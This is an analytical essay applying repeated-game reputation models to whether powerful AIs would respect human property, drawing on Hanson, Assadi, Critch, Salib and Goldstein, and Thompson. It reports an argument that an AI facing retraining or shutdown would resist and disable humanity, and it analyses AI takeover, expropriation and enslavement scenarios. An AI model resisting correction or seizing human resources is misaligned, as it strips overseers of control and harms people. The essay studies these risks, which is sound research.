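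Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof for the case in which observers see every action. Let the strong party always take its best committed action, and suppose that in some round observers gave that action a probability below q. By Bayes' rule, seeing it divides their belief in the committed type by the probability they had given the action, so the belief grows by a factor of more than 1/q. Since no belief can exceed 1, the number of such rounds can't be greater than

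log p / log q,

where p is the initial belief. If observers need a probability of 1/2 before they respond as the strong party wishes, and p is one in a thousand, they can hold out for at most nine rounds. With one in a million, they can hold out for at most 19.

Mailath and Samuelson's main example shows how much a player can lose in those rounds. A firm and a customer choose at the same time. The customer buys either a standard product or a customised one that is worth having only if the firm works hard. The firm earns 2 per round if it works hard for customers who trust it, 0 if it works hard for customers who don't, and 1 if it is lazy and they expect it to be. If p is one in a thousand and the firm always works hard, its average payoff is at least 2δ⁹. At δ = 0.99, this is about 1.83, so building the reputation is worthwhile. At δ = 0.9, it is only 0.77, which is less than the 1 the firm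 would earn by always being lazy, so the guarantee gives it no reason to build the reputation.

The game also has to last long enough for a reputation to form. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that a player's action can end early and for good, as when a successful attack on a currency brings down the central bank defending it. If the game is likely to end before observers stop doubting the strong party, that party may never build its reputation.

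The strong party's most profitable commitment may also be worse for the weak than complete restraint. A customer has reason to buy the customised product if the chance that the firm works hard is just over 1/2. A firm that worked hard just over half the time would therefore keep its customers and earn almost 2.5 per round, instead of the 2 it would earn by always working hard. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) note in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a patient firm can secure nearly 2.5 if observers think it might be committed to this strategy. In the trust game, a strong party using the same strategy would rob just under half of those who trusted it. It would average almost 1.5 per round, while the weak parties would gain almost nothing on average. The strong party needs people to keep exposing their holdings, so how often it honours their trust depends on how much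 robbery they will tolerate.

In a related model by Jehiel and Samuelson, which Mailath and Samuelson describe, such behaviour arises because observers make a simple mistake. They judge a firm by how often it has worked hard and assume that an ordinary firm chooses at random, with the same odds in every round. A patient firm first builds a good enough record if it lacks one. It then lapses as often as it can without losing its customers, working hard again whenever they are about to give up on it.

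A strong party can still build some reputation even if nobody thinks it could be unshakeably honest. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2019) studied a repeated trust game in which every type of strong party gains from betrayal and only the strong party knows how much. Observers' uncertainty affects the highest payoff that each type can reach in equilibrium only through the smallest gain that observers consider possible.

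### Why restraint is harder to establish

The general theorem treats harshness and restraint alike, but three complications make a reputation for restraint more fragile than one for harshness. The first arises when weak parties move before the strong party, as in the trust game. In the chain-store game, an entrant who doubts that the monopolist will fight enters the market, and the monopolist can then show that it fights. In the trust game, a weak party that doubts the strong party's restraint withholds its holdings, so the strong party has no chance to honour them. Mailath and Samuelson explain that the trust game without a last round therefore has an equilibrium in which a patient strong party earns 0, even though observers think it may be committed to honouring what it is entrusted with.

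An endless game can have an equilibrium in which no weaker party ever exposes its holdings. Suppose later parties would trust the strong party equally whether it had honoured or robbed the first party to expose its holdings. That trust could be reasonable, because in an endless game even a known ordinary type may honour holdings for fear of losing future trade. An ordinary type would then rob the first party, which brings 2 instead of 1. The chance of meeting a committed honourer is only 0.1, so no party is willing to go first, and the strong party's type stays unknown. The 20-round game rules out this equilibrium because no one there would trust a known ordinary type again.

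This difficulty does not arise when the weak cannot hide their holdings. In the product example, customers always buy something, so even a firm they distrust can show that it works hard. Similarly, a strong party that already has some people's holdings within reach can build a reputation for restraint by leaving those holdings alone.

Distrust can shut out even a strong party whose interests are the same as everyone else's. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a result from Ely and Välimäki. A doctor knows whether each patient needs an aspirin or a heart transplant and gains only by giving the right treatment. Patients see which treatments earlier patients received, but not which they needed, and suspect that the doctor may be a bad type who always operates. After a run of patients who need surgery, a good doctor would start to look bad and would prescribe aspirin to the next one regardless.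 Patients foresee this and stay away, which leads a good doctor to worry about appearances even earlier. If patients would always hire a doctor they knew to be good, and the doctor values the future enough, then in the only equilibrium nobody ever hires the doctor. A strong party that sometimes had to take charge of other people's property for their own good would face the same problem, because observers would reward it for looking restrained.

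A second complication arises when weak parties expect to meet the strong party again. Wolitzky points out that a clean record convinces observers of what the strong party will do next, but not necessarily that it is committed. A weak party that plays once cares only about that next action, while one that plays repeatedly must also consider how the strong party would respond if the weak party changed its own behaviour. A record of past rounds contains no evidence about that response.

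An example that Mailath and Samuelson adapt from Schmidt shows how a small chance of hostility can keep two patient players from cooperating fully. Both could earn 10 in every round, but the second player cooperates only in alternate rounds. In the others, it gets 9 and the first player loses up to 8. The second player thinks there is a 10% chance that the first is a type that will turn permanently hostile if anyone disturbs this routine. Changing it would bring the second player at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 on average, which is less than the 9.5 it already gets. The fear remains however long the first player behaves well, because the second player never disturbs the routine and so never sees how the first would react. A weak party might likewise keep its holdings hidden from a peaceful neighbour because it fears what would happen if it revealed them.

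This fear does not arise when the strong party's committed action already holds the other side to its minmax payoff, because a change could not leave that side worse off. Wolitzky cites Schmidt's result that a sufficiently patient strong party can then build the reputation even against a long-lived opponent. Fighting holds an entrant to its minmax payoff, but honouring a weak party's holdings leaves that party with more, so it has something to lose.

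### Takings that observers can barely see

The analysis so far assumes that observers see every action clearly. In practice, a strong party might skim a little from an account or move a fence a few metres, and the owner's loss might equally have an innocent explanation. Cripps and colleagues proved that when observers' information is noisy in this way, an ordinary type cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be worthwhile in a single encounter.

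The argument starts with a strong party that has a very good reputation. Suppose observers get a bad report one time in three when it honours their holdings and two times in three when it takes some. They are 99% sure that it is committed to honouring them, and they expect an ordinary, uncommitted type to take. One bad report then lowers their belief only to 98%. Taking only makes a bad report more likely, so it lowers their belief by about half a percentage point on average. An ordinary type that cares little about so small a loss will take. But if it took every round, their belief would typically fall to 50% after about 20 rounds.

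The ordinary type also can't preserve its reputation by never taking. If observers expected both types always to honour holdings, they would attribute every bad report to chance and ignore it. Taking would then not damage the ordinary type's reputation, so it would start taking. Observers can learn from reports only if the ordinary type sometimes takes, and over enough rounds they learn which type it is.

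Levine and Fudenberg's theorem also has a version for noisy signals, so a patient strong party still profits from a reputation that it will eventually lose. Mailath and Samuelson give an example with the same one-in-three and two-in-three signals. A firm that everyone knows to be ordinary is lazy in every round and averages a payoff of 1. If others think it might be committed to hard work, a patient ordinary firm averages at least 1¾ in every equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, though, the firm is almost certain to end up lazy in every round.

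The strong party does well because it loses its reputation in rounds too far ahead to matter much to it, though they matter to the weak parties alive by then. Cripps and colleagues remark that short-lived players may care about their place in the queue, and in the trust game the early places would be much safer. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, a follow-up by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), extends the result to cases where the strong party cannot observe its own reputation because it does not know what signals the others have received.

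A reputation for harshness can escape this decay. Kreps and Wilson note that the monopolist loses nothing by threatening to fight while everyone stays out, so a plan to fight any entrant is already a best response in a single encounter in which nobody enters. The monopolist therefore has no tempting small deviation that would reveal its true type, whereas a strong party that honours exposed holdings is tempted to make one in every round.

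Limiting what observers know can make a reputation last longer, but it sometimes allows repeated exploitation. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, weak parties see only the last K rounds. Their trust grows with the time since the last known exploitation, and an ordinary strong party exploits them whenever those K rounds are clean. It then rebuilds its record before exploiting them again, so weak parties are most at risk when the recent history is spotless. Ekmekci found a better arrangement, in which a ratings agency sees noisy signals of a firm's conduct and publishes only its latest rating. Customers never learn enough to identify the firm's type. They punish the firm for a while after a bad rating, and the prospect of punishment keeps it working hard in all other periods. In this model, a patient firm's reputation remains valuable after every possible history, but only because someone other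 than the firm controls the record.

Small takings are also hard to deter because the victim may prefer to overlook them. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant who takes a share of a disputed prize and a responder who gets a noisy signal of how much was taken. The responder can accept what is left or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. In a single encounter, either the claimant takes the whole prize, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting, or the responder fights regardless of the signal.

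If the encounter is repeated and both sides see the signal, they can agree on a threshold for it. The claimant takes less than the whole prize, and the responder fights whenever the signal crosses the threshold. The responder would rather not fight, because it knows the signal is probably an accident and the claimant has kept to the agreement. It fights anyway because both sides would see it ignore the apparent breach, and that might set off permanent conflict. Wolitzky compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's image of a plate glass window, which nobody can cross without an obvious crash.

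If only the responder sees the signal, deterrence of small takings fails for a large class of strategies. The claimant can't tell whether the responder has ignored a bad signal, so the responder faces no punishment for ignoring one. A responder who expects moderate claims will accept after every signal, and the claimant will then stop being moderate. Deterrence therefore depends on signals that both sides can see, and a strong party that can keep its victims' suspicions private has less to fear from them. The same conclusions hold for what Schelling called salami tactics, in which the claimant takes a little at a time and never gives any back. If a fight can never be called off once it starts, the probability that the two sides are in conflict approaches 1 over time.

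## First view: a shared property order protects even those who produce nothing

In the trust game, the strong party honours one weak party's holdings so that the next weak party will put theirs at risk. This incentive does not protect people who have nothing further to offer. Robin Hanson and Guive Assadi argue that powerful AIs would respect these people's property anyway, because the AIs would rely on the same rules to protect their own property from one another.

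### Hanson's retirees

In the 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make productive partners. For the later period, when robots are far more capable, he compared humans to retirees. Someone choosing a country to retire to would hardly start by surveying its citizens' values. Hanson expected a shared law to let people's "retirement income" buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

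The post doesn't explain why the robots would go on applying their law to humans. Hanson gave a reason in *Chalmers Reply #2*, his response to a paper on superintelligence by the philosopher David Chalmers. Older generations would make contracts that provided for their retirement and paid younger generations to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently, the practice would become deeply entrenched. Later generations would then be reluctant to break the contracts, because doing so might unravel contract law in general, which their own society would depend on. Hanson also advised making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent than other distinctions. That makes sense if the danger is that AIs will find a way to break their contracts with humans without casting doubt on other contracts.

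Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), applied the argument to an economy run by *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. Humans would start out owning everything from which that economy grew, so they could keep substantial wealth in land, shares and patents. People today don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial order on which everyone relies, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. Hanson acknowledged that the comparison is weak in one respect, because workers today expect to retire but ems don't expect to become human. He answered that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

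Ems would run so fast that thousands of years of their history would fit into one human year. The economist Bryan Caplan therefore objected on Econlib (2016) that even a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each em generation would add up to about 40% per human year, which corresponds to roughly 100 generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. Caplan was not satisfied, because on his figures humans would probably not survive long even within that era.

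Caplan's sum assumes the risk is the same in every generation. If each peaceful generation entrenched the law enough to halve the risk for the next, the total risk would never exceed 1%. Hanson's argument about entrenched contracts implies the risk would fall, but he didn't estimate how fast.

### Assadi's fear of being next

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi describes a future in which AIs do all the work and humans live on their investments. The law would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and own assets. Humans could own land and companies, including those that supply AIs with data and computing power, but not the AIs themselves.

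Assadi identifies a second deterrent to AIs seizing human property, besides the fear of being next. Even an AI that felt safe from seizure would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less if they might lose the proceeds. Neither deterrent depends on humans producing anything or on the AIs liking them.

In the basic condition, both losses lower the punishment payoff d, even though no one sets out to punish. This avoids the problem in Aumann's game, where Colin needed a reason to carry out a threat that hurt him, because an AI that stops investing for fear of theft is acting in its own interest.

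Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. They don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy.

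Restraint looks easy in the Alaska example because the other Americans would gain so little by taking Alaska's wealth. Divided among some 340 million people, it would come to about $3,000 each, which is small compared with the security of everything else they own. AIs would at first have far more to gain by taking human property, since humans now own nearly everything. But Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property by earning and investing, and the smaller the human share becomes, the less they would gain by taking it.

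Assadi cites War Communism, Bolshevik policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921, as evidence of what happens when trust in property collapses. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce, banned private trade and planned to abolish money. According to the figures Assadi gives on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

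Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, after losing heavily in the First World War, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the policy. The state also took grain from working peasants, not just factories from their owners, and peasants had good reason to sow less when they expected to lose the harvest. The collapse doesn't show that peasants would have sown less if the state had taken only from people who produced nothing, which is what AIs would be doing to humans in Assadi's scenario.

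The argument is also stronger against total expropriation than against smaller takings. Assadi accepts that partial takings can be economically rational, and expects wars and revolutions in which some owners lose their property. For instance, a tax that fell mainly on idle land could take a lot from humans without reducing any working AI's wages.

Assadi thinks AIs could see the value of property without human instincts. For most of human history, people were hunter-gatherers and had little property. A skilled hunter who refused to share his kills could expect ridicule, then ostracism, and sometimes murder. On this account, people adopted strong property rights because large societies need them to coordinate, and AIs would need them for the same reason. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which might be safer than revolution.

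The AIs need to own something they could lose, so Filan asked why a company would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi answered that the company could train it to hand most of them over, or that the law could give the company a share. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI so reliably could also train it to leave humans alone, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi agreed that this would be true if the training worked forever, but expects the values of later AIs to drift from those of the first ones. The property order is meant to protect humans when that happens.

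### Three rival focal points

A focal point holds only while the losses from moving to another one would exceed the gains. Assadi considers three alternatives that powerful AIs might prefer to the existing order: property for a single AI, property for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, and property for AIs only.

Assadi concedes that the argument would fail if a single AI quickly outgrew the rest of civilisation. There would be no other agents to be alarmed, and an AI that could supply all its own needs would have no use for anyone else's work. Such an AI would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything". The view therefore depends on how likely such a rapid rise is.

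Assadi approaches this through Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. The key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do the research, so that the rate of research rises in proportion to their efficiency. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, until something else limits it, and slows if r is below 1. At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before; at r = 1/2, it takes twice as long.

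Assadi estimates from noisy historical data that there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI. But those data come from a period when computing power and training data were also growing. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate all their own data, so research would probably yield less. In January 2026, Assadi put the probability of such an explosion at 5–10%.

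Assadi expects AIs to gain power gradually instead, because their skills develop unevenly. An AI that far surpasses people at some tasks and lags behind at others has reason to work with them, and it will acquire property under their laws as it does. By the time it no longer needs human labour, its own wealth will depend on those laws. This long shared history matters to the argument, since Assadi thinks the colonists of Tasmania could take everything partly because they and the Tasmanians had never belonged to the same legal order.

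The second alternative is a property order limited to AIs with superhuman powers of coordination. If AIs could act together perfectly, they would not need property rules to keep the peace among themselves, and could rob humans without alarming one another. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate this well. Even fully rational parties may fail to agree when revealing what they know would lose them an advantage, or when they can't commit to keeping a promise. AIs might show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

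AIs might still coordinate with each other well enough to treat humans as people treat animals. Assadi replies that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can. Differences in sophistication within one legal order are common and mostly harmless. For example, Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though he may understand nothing about its corporate structure.

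On AXRP, Filan pointed out that people kill pigs even though pigs have some grasp of not wanting to be killed. If fear of setting a precedent were a strong motive, people who expected AIs to surpass them would want to establish a norm of sparing weaker creatures. Assadi answered that animals don't observe such a norm themselves, and that most people have never thought about AIs in this way, while AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan had the impression that most people who work on AI risk, who have thought about being surpassed, still eat meat. This is casual evidence, and some of them may doubt that future AIs would care what people did to pigs. That doubt matters for Assadi's argument too, because the fear of setting a precedent deters only those who expect their successors to follow it.

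The third alternative is property for all AIs and for no humans. Assadi points out that most of the countless ways to divide the world into groups never lead to war, let alone extermination. Assadi attributes past wars of extermination to irrational ideologies or to groups carrying out threats to keep their credibility. Future conflicts might just as well be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. Assadi thinks the division between AIs and humans would become much more prominent if the law denied all AIs their rights, and cites slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. Giving AIs property is meant to remove that common grievance. It would not remove other differences between humans and all AIs, such as humans' inability to copy themselves.

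### Boundaries as a natural focal point

AIs would inherit Assadi's focal point from human history. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI safety researcher Critch (2022) suggests a basis for it that depends less on history. He uses "boundary" to mean something that actually separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border.

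Critch starts from the folk theorem's result that repeated games can have many equilibria. Bargaining theories narrow the choice, but they depend on what each party would get if talks failed, which he calls the *disagreement point*. Suppose a strong and a weak party can produce 10 together, while alone they can secure 4 and 2. If they can transfer payoffs freely, John Nash's bargaining solution gives each party its fallback plus half of the gain from agreeing. The gain is 4, so the strong party gets 6 and the weak party 4. But if the strong party could seize the weak party's 2 whenever talks failed, the fallbacks would be 6 and 0, and the agreement would become 8 and 2.

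A weak party that produces nothing has no gain to share, so it receives only its fallback, which is 2 if the strong party respects its boundary and 0 if not. Critch lists three things that could protect that fallback: a physical barrier, an existing social convention, or a convention the parties would have agreed on before knowing which of them would be strong. The last is close to Assadi's reasoning, because an AI that can't tell how long it will stay strong has a similar reason to want rules that protect the weak.

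Boundaries of this kind would protect less than Assadi wants to protect. An outsider can see where a body or a fenced garden ends, but nothing physical separates one investor's shares in a data centre from another's. AIs could converge on leaving people's bodies and homes alone and still cancel the investments those people live on.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a later post that builds on Critch's work, adds a reason such norms might spread. If a poker table tolerates a player who deceives the others, an honest player should move to a table that doesn't, so honest tables attract players. For this to protect humans, AIs would have to trade elsewhere when they saw other AIs robbing humans. Humans who produced nothing could not apply that pressure themselves, because nobody would lose anything if they left.

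### Could AIs cut out only the useless?

Filan's main objection on AXRP amounts to a fourth rival focal point, in which property belongs to those who do useful work. Property rights are valuable because they help productive agents coordinate and encourage them to invest. If humans neither coordinate nor invest, giving them those rights brings little benefit. Other Americans can imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place, but a productive AI has much less reason to imagine itself in the place of an idle human.

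Assadi asked Filan to imagine three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. If the AIs dispossessed humans, the A AIs would then be at the bottom and would worry about being next. Filan replied that the AIs would have an obvious place to stop, because as long as the A AIs did some useful work, the others would want them to keep their rights.

Assadi answered that the A AIs won't always be useful. As AI progresses, better systems will replace them, but the A AIs will still own what they have accumulated. They will then be in the same position as the humans, and if they have helped establish a rule that others may rob the useless, the B and C AIs can apply it to them. Assadi compared this to the maxim that whoever does not work shall not eat, which would hurt anyone who plans to retire. The same reasoning applies to the B AIs and then to the C AIs. Each group is strong now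 but expects to be weak later, so it has a reason to protect those who are already weak.

This reply doesn't depend on humans being useful or AIs being fond of them, but it does depend on every powerful AI expecting to become obsolete. Filan found it plausible that progress would continue for a long time but suggested that AIs might eventually reach the best possible design. Assadi responded that fashions and forms of organisation would keep changing even then, so the AIs best suited to one economy might not suit the next. Assadi also asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too if AIs could stay useful through constant upgrades. Filan thought that would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and evolution did not design brains that way.

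The argument also requires that an obsolete AI still have something to protect. An AI that cared more about a goal than about its own survival could transfer its wealth, while still powerful, to a newer AI with the same goal, and would then have less need of a rule protecting those who produce nothing. The argument further assumes that newer AIs would believe that robbing humans sets a precedent for robbing old AIs, which researchers can test with a formal model.

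The fear of being next could also work against humans once someone had seized property. Filan imagined many AIs, each with perhaps a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. If 100 of them acted independently, there is about a 39% chance that at least one would do it, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AIs had property rights and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a closely coordinated society of AIs, that gains power too fast to need anyone else.

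Some AIs might know that they would never become obsolete. Assadi argues that even these AIs could provoke something like a general strike by robbing humans. Filan supposed that the best possible AIs did 60% of the work, lesser AIs did 40% and humans did none. If the best AIs took the humans' property, the lesser ones might fear for their own and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could then kill the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi answered that the lesser AIs could destroy those computers first, and that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple tasks, so the victors would have to rebuild them.

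Filan was unsure whether computers would stay so easy to destroy once they were valuable enough to defend. Either way, the strike would protect humans only while the best AIs needed the lesser ones' labour, so humans' safety would again depend on a weaker party having something to sell.

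## Second view: the weak are safe while they produce something the strong want

A party that benefits from its neighbours' work has a reason to spare them even if it fears no one. If it robbed them, it would lose the benefit of whatever they would have gone on to produce. Salib and Goldstein apply this reasoning to humans and AIs, and propose giving AIs the legal rights they would need to trade.

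### One great fight or many small trades

Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as the other. Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that built it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to retrain it or shut it down, and the AI would then achieve little of what it aimed for. An AI that could plan ahead would have reason to resist. Since the police and the government would side with the company, it would also have reason to disable humanity in general, not just the company.

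| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack, and each gets a third of what it would have received if both had stayed peaceful.

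Threatening AIs with legal penalties doesn't help, because they already expect to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it led humans to exploit AIs without destroying them, with humans getting 3,500 and AIs getting 1,500. AIs would rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone. But this result is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give AIs more than 1,000 to get them to obey. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone, and AIs left alone would attack. Humans might also withdraw the right later, and AIs would know that.

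Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts. An AI might buy some computing time and pay with a new vaccine. A single sale has the same structure as the larger conflict, but on a much smaller scale. Each party gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. A party that takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A court can reduce the payoff from cheating to 2 by making the cheater pay damages. It can do this because a breach this small leaves the courts intact, whereas a successful war on humanity would not.

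Each honest trade is worth only 3, while an unopposed attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends all trade for good, and after 1,667 trades a peaceful player has earned 5,001. If future trades are discounted, it can be that no number of them is enough, though Salib and Goldstein, who leave out discounting, suggest that it would only raise the number needed. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If the parties trade once a day, that is about 0.80 per year, so even a perfectly patient AI would attack if it thought trade had much more than a 20% chance of ending each year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any model of this kind will have such a threshold, and it will be high if the prize for attacking is large compared with a single trade.

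The article also has a three-round version, in which an unopposed attack brings 10 and each round of honest trade brings 4. Three peaceful rounds give each side 12, so neither attacks, even though both know which round is last. Peace holds only because an attacker ends up with 10 in total, however much it earned before. An AI that could keep the 8 from two rounds of trade and then seize another 10 would attack in the last round, and each side, expecting this, would have reason to attack earlier. The main model avoids this problem because nobody knows how many rounds there will be.

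Mutual attack is an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by striking and 0 by waiting. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs these rights early, before they are dangerous. Humans could exploit such weak AIs, so choosing to trade with them instead would mean giving up a gain, which would make it a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

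### Why courts, if reputation works?

Most sellers deliver even though most people never sue anyone. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AXRP interview from June 2025, Filan asked why reputation couldn't support trade with AIs in the same way. His phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and going back there to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. He suggested that companies behave well largely because a cheated customer can complain in public.

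Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but said that it "builds on law as a foundation". Under current law, an owner who emptied an AI's accounts would only be taking their own money. Apple could hardly do business if anyone who knew its passwords could lawfully empty its accounts. Some groups manage without law, as the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described in *Order Without Law*, but they tend to be small, close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Trade between humans and AIs would be vast, and much of it would be between strangers.

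The payoffs in the article suggest that Filan is right about regular trading partners. Without a court, a cheater gets 5 once and then 1 per round if the victim stops dealing with it, compared with 3 per round for honest trade. By the basic condition, honest trade yields at least as much as cheating whenever δ is at least 1/2, and partners who trade often can easily meet that threshold. Courts add trade between parties who may never meet again, which increases the total that an attacker would lose.

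### When human work stops being worth buying

The model requires the payoff of 3 to continue every round. At first, AIs could trade with humans solely to get things humans already own, such as computers, but this trade would end once the AIs had bought them. After that, humans would have to sell their work.

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better than people at every valuable task eventually, though perhaps later than many assume. They argue that trade could continue even then because of *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each party gives up to do a task, not on who does it better. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in legal fees she could have earned. Similarly, an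 AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing time it could spend finding primes.

Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, hiring people makes sense, because people don't run on chips. If it is short of energy, it would do better to do the repairs itself, because that would take less energy than a person needs to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage first, for instance by developing fusion power.

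Besides energy, people use land, water and materials, all of which an AI short of chips might want for chip factories. Comparative advantage explains why Alice hires Betty when Betty already has an office and enough to eat, but not why Alice would leave Betty the office if she could take it and earn more from it than Betty's work was worth to her.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which would run a real risk by attacking. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. A stronger AI has less to gain from peace. If it had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5%, it could expect about 90% from fighting, and humans would have to live on less than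 a tenth of the total to keep the peace. If AIs could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade, Salib and Goldstein think humans would die whether or not they gave the AIs rights.

Trade could also help a moderately powerful AI become a highly powerful one, since it could spend its earnings on better hardware or weapons. A later war would be worse for humans than the one trade had prevented. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power an AI gained by breaking this rule, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. These measures are meant to preserve a balance of power, but the trading model doesn't show that they would succeed.

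### Surviving without being respected

Thompson (2026) considers far more powerful AIs in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first written in 2025 and revised in June 2026. The paper describes an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and cares nothing for the humans who own the zinc. Thompson starts with humans who can defend themselves, then gradually weakens their position.

In the sanctions model, humans can still punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity or computing power. The AI trades instead of stealing if it expects to be punished. But humans will ignore a theft if they would lose more by punishing it than they lost to the theft, so the AI can steal small amounts without being punished.

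In the flight model, the AI is too strong for humans to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. Humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can trade with them, steal everything, or *skim*, which means taking little enough that they stay. Each round, it gets S if it steals everything, T if it skims, E if it trades, and s once the humans have left. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, and that humans leave for good if the AI steals everything.

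The basic condition on δ applies here too, with T as the payoff from restraint, S as the payoff from taking and s as the punishment payoff. Skimming is at least as good as stealing everything when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the threshold for δ is 6/9, or 2/3. At δ = 0.8, skimming is worth 20 and stealing everything is worth 14, so the AI skims. At δ = 0.5, skimming is worth 8 and stealing everything is worth 11, so it steals everything.

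The AI never trades, however patient it is. If E is 0.5, trading forever at δ = 0.8 is worth only 2.5. Because E is lower than s, the AI gains more by robbing whoever remains than by paying everyone, even if people could credibly threaten to leave over the smallest theft. The weak survive in this model and keep some of what they make, but the strong party takes from them in every round, so it does not respect their holdings as a property order would require.

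Also, fleeing protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes a rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If every AI took as much as the local one, people would gain nothing by moving. They would also have to leave their land and mines behind.

In the tax model, people cannot escape, either because one AI is far stronger than the rest or because the AIs work together. The condition on δ is the same, but s is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. An AI that is patient enough therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure claim on a share of all output has an "encompassing interest" in keeping output high. Such an AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more.

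Thompson expects AIs to be patient, since they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed giving AIs only short-term goals, to make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. But Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more inclined to take everything at once.

A taxed population could still be very badly off. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and argues that a patient AI would give its human slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. Slaves don't control even their own bodies, so the AI would have taken every holding they had.

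The tax model also depends heavily on s, the AI's payoff after it has ruined the people who worked for it. If it learned to run the mines with robots and could get 3 per round without human workers, then with S = 10 and T = 4 the threshold for δ would rise from 0.67 to 0.86. If the robots brought in 4, no δ below 1 would be high enough. Thompson keeps these payoffs fixed over time and justifies the value of human work by comparative advantage, as Salib and Goldstein do. But if the robots improved every year, s would rise too, and a patient AI would anticipate that from the start.

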